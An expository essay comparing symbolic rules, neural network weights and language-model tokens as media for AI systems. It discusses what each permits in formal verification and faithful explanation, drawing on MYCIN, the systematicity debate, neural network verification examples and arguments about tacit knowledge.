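# How the representational medium of an AI system affects what can be verified and explained

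## Symbols, weights and tokens, and what checking and explaining mean

The representational medium of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the kind of structure in which the system stores and processes information. Builders of AI systems have mostly used symbols, weights and tokens. A symbolic system applies explicit rules to discrete symbols, roughly as a student applies the rules of algebra. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers called weights. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a neural network that takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

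Researchers have long disagreed about how much the choice of medium matters. Some hold that it determines what a system can represent, what anyone can prove about it and how far people can understand it. Others think it determines very little. The question matters in practice because the most capable systems now run on weights, which people can't read the way they read rules.

### Three media

Symbolic systems dominated AI research from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s. The Logic Theorist, a program Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in 1955 and 1956, proved 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Newell and Simon later proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that manipulating symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) recounts how Alain Colmerauer and Robert Kowalski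 discovered in 1972 that logical sentences written in a certain style can run as a computer program. This discovery became the basis of the programming language Prolog. A Prolog program consists of facts and if-then clauses, and running it means searching for a proof.

Expert systems, the first AI programs to succeed commercially, stored specialists' knowledge in a similar way. MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood, had about 450 rules. Scott, Clancey and colleagues print one of them, Rule 009, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*: if the Gram stain of the organism is negative and its shape is a coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a certainty of 0.8, that the organism is Neisseria. A physician who has never programmed can check this rule against a textbook.

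In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described idealised neurons that add up weighted inputs and fire when the total reaches a threshold, and they showed that networks of such neurons can perform every logical function. Finding good weights for a network with several layers was hard, and the revival of neural networks in the 1980s owed much to a procedure for doing so. *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described this procedure, which repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. Units in the middle of the network came to represent important features of the task without a programmer specifying what they should represent.

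Such a network contains two kinds of numbers: weights, which stay fixed once training ends, and activations, which the network computes for each input. Every layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

In a language model, the input and output of this machinery are tokens. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the steps. The model first maps each input token to a vector, a list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector, so that in "The student chose the class because it was easy" the vector for "it" can reflect its link to "class". After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. One is added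 to the text, and the process repeats on the longer text.

A language model therefore uses two media. Its input and output are tokens, and everything between is arithmetic on activations. The text also works as a scratchpad, since whatever the model writes becomes input for its next step. Recent models use this by writing a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before they answer. Millière and Buckner note that this lets them solve problems with many dependent steps that they could not solve in a single pass through the network. But each token of the chain comes from a full pass of unwritten computation, and predicting the next token doesn't require the words to describe that computation.

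The borders between the media are blurred. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) places them on a spectrum from the vectors inside a network, through graphs and causal models, then logic programs and annotated code, to formal languages with unambiguous meanings. People can inspect and alter more toward the formal end, but they often have to write the representations by hand.

### One function in three media

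Take three statements, A, B and C, and ask whether at least two of them are true. A programmer working in rules could write three clauses:

- yes, if A and B
- yes, if A and C
- yes, if B and C

A single neuron does the same job with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it fires when 1×A + 1×B + 1×C ≥ 2. In tokens, a short text ends with the answer. If A is true, B is false and C is true, the text might read: "A is true, which makes one. B is false, so the count is still one. C is true, which makes two. Two is enough, so yes."

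| A | B | C | Clauses that apply | Neuron's sum | Running count in the text | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | none | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | none | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | B and C | 2 | 0, 1, 2 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A and C | 2 | 1, 1, 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A and B | 2 | 1, 2, 2 | yes |
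| 1 | 1 | 1 | all three | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | yes |

Three statements allow only eight combinations, so the table proves that the rule, the neuron and the counting procedure compute the same function. It proves nothing about a language model asked to follow the counting procedure, because such a model might write eight correct texts today and get one of them wrong tomorrow.

Checking every row soon becomes impractical, because each added statement doubles the table, and thirty statements give more than a billion rows. A shorter argument works for the neuron. A true statement adds exactly 1 to the sum and a false one adds nothing, so the sum is the number of true statements. This argument holds for any number of inputs, and it also explains why the neuron gives the answers it does.

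This argument depends on the weights being so simple, though. A neuron with weights 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 and a threshold of 1.9 computes the same function, but its sum no longer counts anything. We instead have to notice that the two smallest weights together exceed the threshold (0.9 + 1.1 = 2.0) and that the largest weight alone (1.3) does not. Training has no particular tendency to produce the simpler weights.

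### Content and carrier

Philosophers distinguish what a representation is about, its content, from the thing that does the representing, its vehicle or carrier. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a map, where the lines on the paper are the carrier and the territory is the content. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, have often conflated the two, using the word "feature" both for a dog's floppy ear in a picture and for the unit in the network that responds to it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that distinguishing them yields two lines of research, one into what a model represents and another into which parts of the model do the representing.

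A medium is a kind of carrier. In the two-of-three example, the number 2 inside the neuron and the word "two" in the text both carry the content that two of the statements are true. The three clauses have no carrier for that content, because they mention only pairs and never a count. Another programmer could have written rules that count, so a difference between two programs is not necessarily a difference between their media.

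MYCIN's programmers stipulated what the symbol GRAMNEG stood for, but researchers have to find out what an activation represents. Millière and Buckner give two conditions that most philosophical theories of representation share. The activation must reliably carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information. For example, to find out whether a language model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the number from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry the information. To test whether the model uses the information, they remove it and see whether the model starts producing verbs that disagree with their subjects. On Millière and Buckner's account, even both results together are incomplete, because a real representation can be wrong, and saying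 when it is wrong requires a theory of what the activation has the function of representing.

### Specification and formal verification

A specification is a precise statement of the property that a system or an output should have. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the system or output meets its specification in every case the specification covers. For a network that computes a function f, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) writes the problem as

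∀x ∈ X, ψ(f(x))

that is, for every input x in an admissible set X, the property ψ holds of the output. In practice verification programs work from the other end and search for a counterexample, an x in X for which the property fails. If the program establishes that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. A test covers only the input that somebody tried.

Programs and proofs can both be checked against a specification. For a theorem, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the specification is usually the formal statement, and the proof is checked against it. A proof checker such as Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from stated rules.

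*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two tiny networks, each with two numerical inputs, x₁ and x₂, three hidden neurons and one output. The first network's weights are all 1, −1 or 0, and a line of algebra shows that it computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of its inputs. The second has the same structure but weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what this network computes. It returns 3.049 for inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93.

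Judging by those three tests, the second network also returns approximately the larger number. Suppose the specification is that the output lies within 1 of the larger input. This can be proved by hand for inputs between 0 and 100 with x₂ at least as large as x₁. The third hidden neuron stays at zero, the other two never go below zero, and the output is 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂, which is never off by more than 0.69. Without the condition that x₂ is at least as large as x₁, the property fails, since the network returns 107.9 for inputs of 100 and 0. So it is possible to prove a property of a network from its weights, at least when there are nine of them, but the proof covers only inputs that meet its conditions.

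The specification is often harder to produce than the proof. Bollig gives the example of a classifier that sorts pictures of animals. To verify that it labels dogs as dogs, someone would have to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could do that would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore verify properties they can define, such as robustness, which requires that small changes to a picture don't change its label. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that the guarantee from any proof also depends on its assumptions and on how well the formal model matches the system people run.

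### Explanation and faithfulness

Here, an explanation is an account from which a person can see why a system gave an output or predict what it would do in other cases. MYCIN is the easy case, because a physician could ask the program for its reasons. When it asked whether an infection was hospital-acquired, the physician could type WHY, and it printed the goal it was pursuing, the facts it already had and the rule that connected them. Typing HOW printed the grounds for a conclusion. In the sample dialogue that Scott and colleagues print, one such reply is "You said so", with the number of the question. They argue that if the rules are clear enough, printing them is explanation enough.

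*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective on the MYCIN project, reports that the system lacked the knowledge of why a rule's conclusion follows from its premise. A student who wanted to know how a negative Gram stain relates to Neisseria could get the rule connecting them, but not the reason for it.

A network has no rules to print, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for what Williams and colleagues describe as a mechanism, meaning parts and activities whose organised interaction produces the behaviour and which therefore show where to intervene to change it. Other researchers ask the model to explain itself in words, or they highlight the parts of the input that seem to have mattered. These two kinds of explanation raise a new problem because they can be wrong about the system.

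An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output, and plausible if it convinces people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), gives the example of describing a model as "deciding to soften bad news". That description is easy to believe but may not match the computation. The paper also cites a good minimal test, which is to randomize the model's weights and run the explanation method again. If the explanations stay the same, they don't reflect the model's computation.

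Beyond that minimum, tests of faithfulness disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several, including two that delete parts of the input. Sufficiency keeps only the parts that the explanation cites and measures how far the score for the output drops; a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness deletes the cited parts instead, so a large drop is good.

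The two tests give opposite results for the two-of-three neuron when A and B are true, C is false, and a deleted statement counts as false. If the explanation is "because A is true", deleting A flips the answer to no, which is the best possible score for comprehensiveness. Keeping only A also flips the answer to no, which is the worst possible score for sufficiency. Both tests worked correctly. "Because A" can mean that the answer depended on A or that A was enough for it, and only the first is true here. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, which people have to complete for each use. United States law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, so how lenders complete the requirement affects what an applicant learns.

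Their definition concerns a model's behaviour on a given input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a more demanding one, which requires the explanation to reflect the underlying reasoning process. An explanation can meet the first definition and fail the second even for one neuron. If all three statements are true, the explanation "A and B are both true, so yes" gets full marks on both deletion tests, even though the neuron added three numbers and compared no pairs. Tests on inputs and outputs alone cannot catch this, which is why written reasoning is such a hard case. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) faults chain of thought because nothing ties the text to the computation.

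### Three questions and two forms of the claim

What people can prove about a system, what they can understand of it, and what the system can check about its own output are separate questions, and much of the dispute comes from answering one with evidence about another. A solver might prove that a network's output stays within safe bounds without giving its user any idea how the network works. A physician could follow each of MYCIN's 450 rules individually, although nobody had proved anything about all of them together. A language model can write a formal proof and submit it to Lean, whose check is equally reliable even if nobody understands the model's weights. But Lean has to do the checking. If the model merely writes that it has checked its work, that statement is what *Accountable partial understanding* calls a generated assertion, not a verified claim.

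In its strong form, the central claim is that the medium determines what is possible. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar argument about representation in 1988. As Millière and Buckner report it, neural networks either fail to capture the systematic way in which thoughts combine, or succeed by implementing a symbolic system underneath. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies the strong claim to verification. It says that because neural networks lack explainability, people can only test them, and tests can reveal defects but never prove their absence, whereas verification can provide that proof for traditional systems. Read literally, this is false of Bollig's second network, which has nine weights, but the claim is presumably meant for much larger networks. The same work also mentions systems whose inputs are sights or sentences that need interpretation, unlike an autopilot,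 which maps numbers to numbers. That difficulty would remain in any medium because it comes from writing the specification.

The weak form is that the medium changes how large the system has to be, how long a proof takes and how much labour an explanation requires. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, 2026) reports a result that fits this form better. Replacing the process that generates a network's vectors with an equation that makes a symbolic structure explicit left the network's behaviour largely unchanged, both in networks trained on lists and in large language models working on arithmetic, logic, code and language. If that result holds widely, a system built from weights can still have symbolic structure, though the structure is hard to find. The strong form could still be right, because the behaviour was not entirely the same, so a proof about the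 equation is not yet a proof about the network.

The two forms also call for different evidence. A single clear counterexample refutes a claim of impossibility, while a claim about cost needs measurements. Four positions divide over them:

- People can check and explain only what a system does in explicit symbols; *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, a post on the blog of the magazine Communications of the ACM, takes this side and cites John McCarthy's warning that the designers of AI built on empirical methods would not understand how it works.
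- The best abilities of a neural network rest on patterns that nobody can put into rules, so a demand for rules is a demand to give up the abilities.
- Size and training determine what a system can do, and the medium makes no real difference.
- A medium sets costs and not absolute limits, so that what one medium can do another can do too, at a price that may be trivial or ruinous.

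## The view that only explicit symbols can be checked and explained

The physical symbol system hypothesis, the oldest statement of the idea behind this view, ties general intelligence to the manipulation of symbols. Newell and Simon set it out in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture. A physical symbol system contains physical patterns that stand for things, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that turn some expressions into others. For example, a student doing algebra on paper turns x + 2 = 5 into x = 3 by a rule that depends only on the form of the equation.

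Part of the evidence for the hypothesis came from watching people solve logic puzzles. They considered several ways forward, tried the most promising one and backed up when it failed, and programs that followed the same procedure solved the same problems. The hypothesis only has content if a "symbol" must have a recognisable meaning and combine with other symbols. If every 0 or 1 in a computer's memory counted as a symbol, a neural network running on that computer would be a symbol system too, and the hypothesis would exclude nothing.

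Newell and Simon's claim was about intelligence, but it understandably appeals to people who want to verify what a system does. If thinking consists of turning expressions into other expressions by rules, then a record of the expressions is a record of the thinking, and anyone who knows the rules can check it line by line.

### The argument from systematicity

In 1988, with neural networks back in fashion, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that the mind can't be a network at the level where it has thoughts. Their main argument goes roughly like this:

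1. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Nobody has just one of these abilities.
2. This needs an explanation, because it could have been otherwise. A person who learned English by memorising a huge phrase book could know one sentence and have no idea about the other.
3. The explanation is that sentences have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, one pattern gives both sentences.
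4. Understanding a sentence involves having the thought that it expresses, so thoughts come in the same families as sentences.
5. The mental representations behind the two thoughts must therefore share their parts, just as the two sentences do.
6. The nodes of a network have no such parts. A network can have a node for John loving the girl and none for the girl loving John, so nothing about networks explains why minds are never like that.

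Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that most animals are systematic too. It would be very odd if an animal could learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one where the triangle is larger.

The argument depends mostly on step 6, which they illustrate with two machines. The first has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the tape, the machine writes P. The expression "A&B" literally contains "A". The second is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The labels are only for the reader's convenience, so swapping them would not affect how the network runs, whereas changing the symbols on the tape changes what the first machine does.

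An obvious repair is to give the network nodes for features, such as John-as-agent, loves, and Mary-as-patient, but this can fail when someone holds two beliefs at once. Believing that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally switches on the same six features as believing that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Finer features, such as John-as-lover-of-Mary, would separate the two cases, but the network would then need about as many features as there are sentences. It could instead use a grammar to build complex features out of simple ones, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this is the theory they already defend.

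### Why form makes inference checkable

Their account of inference also explains why symbolic reasoning is so easy to check. In a well-designed formal language, the grammar of a sentence encodes the part of its meaning that matters for inference. Any sentence of the form "P and Q" entails P, whatever P and Q are about and however complex they are. Once someone is convinced that the rule never leads from truth to falsehood, they only need to check that each line of an argument has the right form. A simple program can do this, and proof checkers such as Lean rely on it.

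A network could, by contrast, have a separate node for every conjunction that can be formed from ten basic statements. Ignoring order, there are 1,013 conjunctions with two or more members, and 5,110 inferences from a conjunction to one of its members. Each inference needs its own connection, and the correctness of one connection is no evidence that another is correct. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that such a network could draw the inference from conjunctions with three or five members but fail with four or six, or draw it only from premises acquired on a Tuesday.

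Checking by form also requires symbols to keep their meaning from one line to the next. For example, if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" means the same thing in both premises. Paul Smolensky, who defended networks, had suggested that what a network represents by "coffee" would vary with the context, and that a family resemblance between the variants might be enough. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that nobody had come up with a kind of resemblance that guarantees the conclusion about turtles. I think this is their best point for verification, because it doesn't depend on any claim about how human minds work.

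### Chalmers's reply and the defenders' answers

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that if part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is valid, it establishes a conclusion they didn't intend and that is demonstrably false: that no network can have structured representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves grant that a network can implement a Turing machine, including its symbols, so the argument must contain a mistake.

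Chalmers traced the error to the difference between localist and distributed representation. A localist network represents each thing with one unit, like the node for A&B, while a distributed network uses a pattern of activity across many units. Fodor and Pylyshyn had set this difference aside because spreading a representation over many units doesn't give it meaningful parts. They were right about that, but a network may not need such parts to be systematic.

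A network can perform operations that depend on a sentence's structure even when no unit stands for a single part of the sentence. Suppose each person has a number, say 1 for John and 2 for the girl, and two units represent "x loves y", one holding x + y and the other x − y. "John loves the girl" is then (3, −1), and "the girl loves John" is (3, 1). Neither unit stands for John or the girl, but a single weight of −1 on the second unit swaps lover and loved for every pair of people, including pairs the network was not trained on. Smolensky's tensor products are a more general scheme of this kind, and Chalmers reported experiments in which distributed representations supported such operations.

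Defenders can answer with a dilemma from *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994). A network either merely associates unstructured representations, and so can't account for much of cognition, or processes complex ones, and so only implements a classical symbol system. In the toy example, half the sum of the two units gives the lover and half their difference gives the loved, so a defender can say that the parts were there all along, though an opponent can reply that the network never computes those values. Fodor and Pylyshyn's own definition favours the opponent, since they require the parts of a symbol structure to be real physical parts that cause what the system does.

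Fodor and Brian McLaughlin also argued that it isn't enough for a network to be capable of systematic thought, because minds are systematic as a matter of natural law and a theory has to explain why. But a symbolic program doesn't have to be systematic either. A programmer could easily add a condition that lets the program infer P from P&Q only on certain days. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that a theory with structured representations would have to "go out of its way" to produce such gaps, which suggests that the gaps would take extra effort to produce, rather than that they are impossible.

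The dispute was never settled. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* accepts that the 1988 argument fails but holds that its conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples, while *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether the networks built by then had met the challenge. More recently, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani sided with Chalmers in *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*. They read later work as evidence that networks can approximate compositional competence through many soft constraints, without explicit rules. An approximation may be enough for a theory of the mind, since people also lose track of long sentences, but a proof that covers every case requires more.

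### McCarthy's warning

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, spent his career on logical approaches to it. Walid Saba writes in a post for Communications of the ACM that McCarthy accepted that empirical methods, such as neural networks or simulated evolution, might well produce some kind of AI, but thought its designers would not understand it.

Saba illustrates the worry with two imaginary agents that evaluate 3 × (5 + 2). One applies definitions of addition and multiplication. The other has seen many worked examples and looks for a similar one. Both may answer 21, but only the first can show why and handle any other expression. Saba concludes that a system lacking any one of understanding, explanation and generalization lacks all three, and that networks will therefore never reason or plan.

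That prediction was wrong, because networks now do both. It rested partly on the failure of 2024 models at a sliding-tile puzzle. The prediction's failure also weakens the link Saba drew between the three abilities, because people have built systems that generalize well without being able to explain them. But McCarthy's warning was about what designers would understand, so it still applies when systems perform well and, if anything, matters more then.

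### Symbols at the points where someone has to check

Most people who hold this view today accept neural networks but want symbols wherever something has to be checked. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, which came out of a research seminar, organises such designs along four spectrums, which are reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. Assurances matter most here. At one end of that spectrum, engineers train networks without any stated requirements. Further along, training penalises outputs that break a rule, which makes violations rarer but does not rule them out. A stricter design adds a final layer that gives zero probability to any output that breaks the rule. At the far end, engineers build the requirement into the network's architecture.

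One of the paper's examples is software that predicts missing facts in a database. A network that works by similarity between vectors can't guarantee that its predictions are true. A symbolic check can remove predictions that violate known constraints, such as one that lists a city as somebody's mother, but it won't catch a false prediction that satisfies those constraints, such as one that lists the wrong woman.

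AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical proofs, is a harder case for the view. Its proofs are in Lean, so their correctness is guaranteed, but the network can't explain why it proposes one lemma and not another. This is a good result for anyone who wants correct theorems, but the view is usually that symbols make a system both checkable and explainable, and here they only make its output checkable. The RAIL paper acknowledges this asymmetry, and also that its treatment is only qualitative so far, with no metrics for placing a system on any of the four scales.

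Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, proposes putting symbols inside the computation as well, at several checkpoints that a model passes through on its way to an output. Each checkpoint holds a concept that people can read without special tools, and the rest of the computation must depend on that concept, so that changing its value changes what follows. In Yang's example, a system handles a customer's refund request, and the company audits the refund amount before any money moves.

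Suppose the customer paid $80 and the checkpoint shows a refund of $800. A one-line rule that refunds may not exceed the price stops the payment, and a clerk can correct the figure. Now suppose the customer wrote that the parcel was late but undamaged, and the network recorded "damaged". The refund of $80 obeys the rule and goes through. A checkpoint lets people test a symbol against other symbols, but a network still chooses the symbol, and the test does not show whether it chose the right one.

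Yang argues against requiring either less or more than the proposal does. Checking only the final output comes too late, and a written chain of thought may not match the computation. A single checkpoint shows one moment in a process with many steps, which is too little to trace an error to its source. Yang, though on the symbolic side, concedes that making everything readable would greatly reduce the model's capacity. Networks seem to pack many more concepts into their activations than they have dimensions, by giving the concepts directions that are nearly at right angles. If every direction had to carry one clean meaning, the number of concepts would grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, when it could otherwise grow exponentially.

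Obtaining the symbols is also a problem. Yang considers it intractable to hand-write a symbol system that covers everything a general language model covers, and cites Cyc, an attempt that began in the 1980s. Yang instead suggests merging existing symbol systems with data-driven methods. That may work, but someone would then have to check what those methods produced.

### MYCIN's answers

MYCIN, the 1970s program for diagnosing infections, had none of these complications because physicians supplied its rules and it contained no neural network. If the view holds for any system, it should hold for this one.

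The program worked backward from goals. To identify an organism, it searched for rules that could conclude an identity, and any condition it couldn't yet settle became a new goal. Eventually it reached a condition that it could settle only with information from the physician. It recorded this process in a tree of goals and rules, and Scott and colleagues describe how it used the tree to produce explanations.

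In the sample dialogue, typing WHY at the question about a hospital-acquired infection moves MYCIN one step up the tree, to Rule 037. The organism is already known to be Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under this rule, if the infection did not come from the hospital, MYCIN concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moves up to Rule 003, which uses the family to work out the organism's identity. HOW moves down the tree. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 027. MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion, by finding the condition that had blocked the relevant rules.

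The program generated these explanations directly from its rules. The rules used a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template whose blanks the program filled in. Because the rule on the screen was the rule that had run, the explanation was faithful almost by construction. No explanation of a large neural network comes with comparable assurance that it is faithful.

### What the rules left out

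William Clancey worked on MYCIN, then tried to use its rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. The explanations helped surprisingly little. Clancey works out why in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 paper.

The standard example is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8 years old. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth but, as with the rule about Neisseria, MYCIN did not contain this reason. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls puzzling over the rule in 1975 because he understood every word but had no idea why it was correct. Wallis and Shortliffe give another example, a rule for combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, which omits that the two drugs reinforce each other against certain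 serious infections.

The missing reasons matter for treatment as well as teaching. A doctor who knows why the tetracycline rule exists also knows when to break it, for instance when the infection might kill the child and the drug will only stain some teeth, but MYCIN could not make that judgment.

Clancey found that much of MYCIN's strategy was hidden too. A rule about alcoholism first checked that the patient was over 17, so that the program wouldn't ask about a child's drinking, but nothing in the rule distinguished this condition from the medical ones. When several rules bore on the same goal, MYCIN tried them in the order in which people had entered them, and this often determined which question came first. If a student asked why the program had considered one disease before another, the reason might be only that someone had entered one rule earlier.

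Even the numbers in the rules were hard to interpret. A certainty of 0.8 could reflect both how strong the evidence was and how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing a treatment. The rule didn't separate the two, so a physician could read all of it and still not know what the number meant, a problem people usually associate with neural network weights.

Defenders of symbols can fairly reply that Clancey could find the gaps because he could read the rules, and that the repair was to write more symbols. He helped build a successor, NEOMYCIN, which stated the strategy explicitly in rules such as "if there are unusual causes, then pursue them". Another program restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection, from the organism's entry into the body to the first symptoms. It could explain, for example, that alcoholism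 makes it easier for organisms from the mouth and throat to reach the lungs.

Rebuilding the rules for NEOMYCIN took many hours with the people who had written them, though, and physicians often couldn't say why a rule they followed was correct. The explanations also had no natural stopping place. Explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, and how much of that to include depends on what the listener already knows.

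By 1993 Clancey had concluded that transparency depends on how a design relates to the practices of the people who use it, and that no system of representation is transparent on its own. As a young researcher, Clancey had labelled a printout of Mycin's rules "What Mycin Knows", but now thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

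## The view that a network's best abilities cannot be put into rules

People can do many things they can't explain, like the physicians who followed a rule without being able to say why it was correct. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that the best part of an expert's knowledge can't be put into rules, and that neural networks succeed because they don't need rules. They agree with the defenders of symbols that the medium limits what a system can do, but they think symbols are the inadequate medium.

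### Knowing more than we can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word "tacit" for knowledge that cannot be put into rules. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without knowing how, or while having the wrong idea of how they do it. Recognising a face is similar. The British police had a file of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. Medical students can memorise every symptom in a textbook, but they have to see patients to learn what the symptoms look like.

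Polanyi's claim is only about what the person with the skill can tell, so it is weaker than it may sound. He grants that someone studying a cyclist's movements might find out how the cyclist stays upright. He also cites an experiment in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of them followed by an electric shock. They came to anticipate the shock but named the wrong syllables when asked. The experimenters, however, had a complete rule for when the shocks came, because they had a list of the shock syllables.

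Polanyi adds that people spoil a skill when they attend to its details, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. This is a fact about human attention and does not apply to inspecting a network, because researchers can record every activation without disturbing the network.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, applied similar ideas to expert systems. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that rules belong to the early stages of learning. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed, while an experienced driver does it by feel. Interviewing experts for their rules therefore yields the beginner's version of the skill. This explains well why hand-written rules disappointed people, but it leaves open whether an outside observer could work out better rules.

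### Smolensky's level below concepts

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, made the idea more exact. Novices consciously follow rules stated in words. Science and law depend on knowledge in this form because it is public, people can check one another's conclusions, and beginners can use it. Intuition, which for Smolensky includes perception, fluent speech and most skilled performance, has none of these advantages.

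Cognitive scientists had usually assumed that intuition also follows rules, but unconsciously. Smolensky proposed instead that it works like a network whose units stand for things finer than concepts, and that no description of it in terms of concepts is complete, formal and precise. One network of the time, which turned English verbs into their past tenses, represented "go" as a pattern over many features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Equations for the units describe such a network exactly, while a rule like "add -ed" describes it approximately at best.

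Smolensky grants that an ordinary computer can simulate any such network, but the symbols in the simulating program stand for activations and weights, not verbs. So an exact set of rules does exist, but the thesis is that people don't think in its terms. Smolensky was stating a hypothesis more than defending it, and expected a serious test to be at least ten years away. Even McCarthy (1987), in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, thought it well worth exploring the conjecture that the symbolic level is not self-sufficient.

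### Cheng's argument

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues for a stronger conclusion by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes what the model does on every input.
3. Such a rule set is functionally equivalent to an expert system.
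4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models, as forty years of history show.
5. So no such rule set covers everything the model can do, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng infers that the valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules can't capture, because expert systems already had the abilities that rules can capture. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. Each of his cuts depends on the angle of his wrist, the wear on the blade, the gap between the bones and much else, and the best value of each depends on all the rest. Apprentices can learn this only by practising until they grasp it, an experience known in Chinese tradition as *wu*.

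The argument fails because "expert system" means different things in steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it means any readable rule set, including those nobody has written. In step 4 it means the programs people built by interviewing specialists. Those programs were weaker than today's language models, but this doesn't show that every possible rule set would be weaker.

The program that runs a model, together with the model's weights, is a rule set as strong as the model. Every step is an instruction such as "multiply these two numbers and add the result to the total", which a person could carry out on paper. Researchers can also rewrite some networks exactly as decision trees, which consist of yes-or-no questions. Cheng would presumably reply that nobody can read billions of instructions. That is true, but then "human-readable" means "small enough to read", and it follows at most that small rule sets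 are weaker than language models. Cheng nearly concedes this by writing that a thick enough manual could describe Cook Ding's skill in theory, though not in practice.

"Human-readable" could also mean "stated in concepts that people have", which would bring the argument closer to Smolensky's. But the history of expert systems is poor evidence for that version of the argument, since the systems might have failed because they had too few rules or the wrong ones, not because people lacked the necessary concepts.

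Cheng also argues that any description of a network, including a set of rules, loses something because language and mathematics are discrete and networks are continuous. But the formula x² + y² = 1 uses a few discrete symbols to describe every point of a continuous circle exactly. A computer also stores a model's weights as a finite string of zeros and ones, so a discrete description of them already exists.

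Cheng thinks a model cannot explain itself, arguing that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a complex formal system from fully describing itself. The theorem is actually about which statements a consistent system of arithmetic can prove, and writing a program that prints its own complete code is a standard programming exercise. Cheng also argues that using a larger model to explain a smaller one only moves the problem, because someone must then explain the larger one. But people who can test an explanation don't need to understand the model that produced it, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone thought of it.

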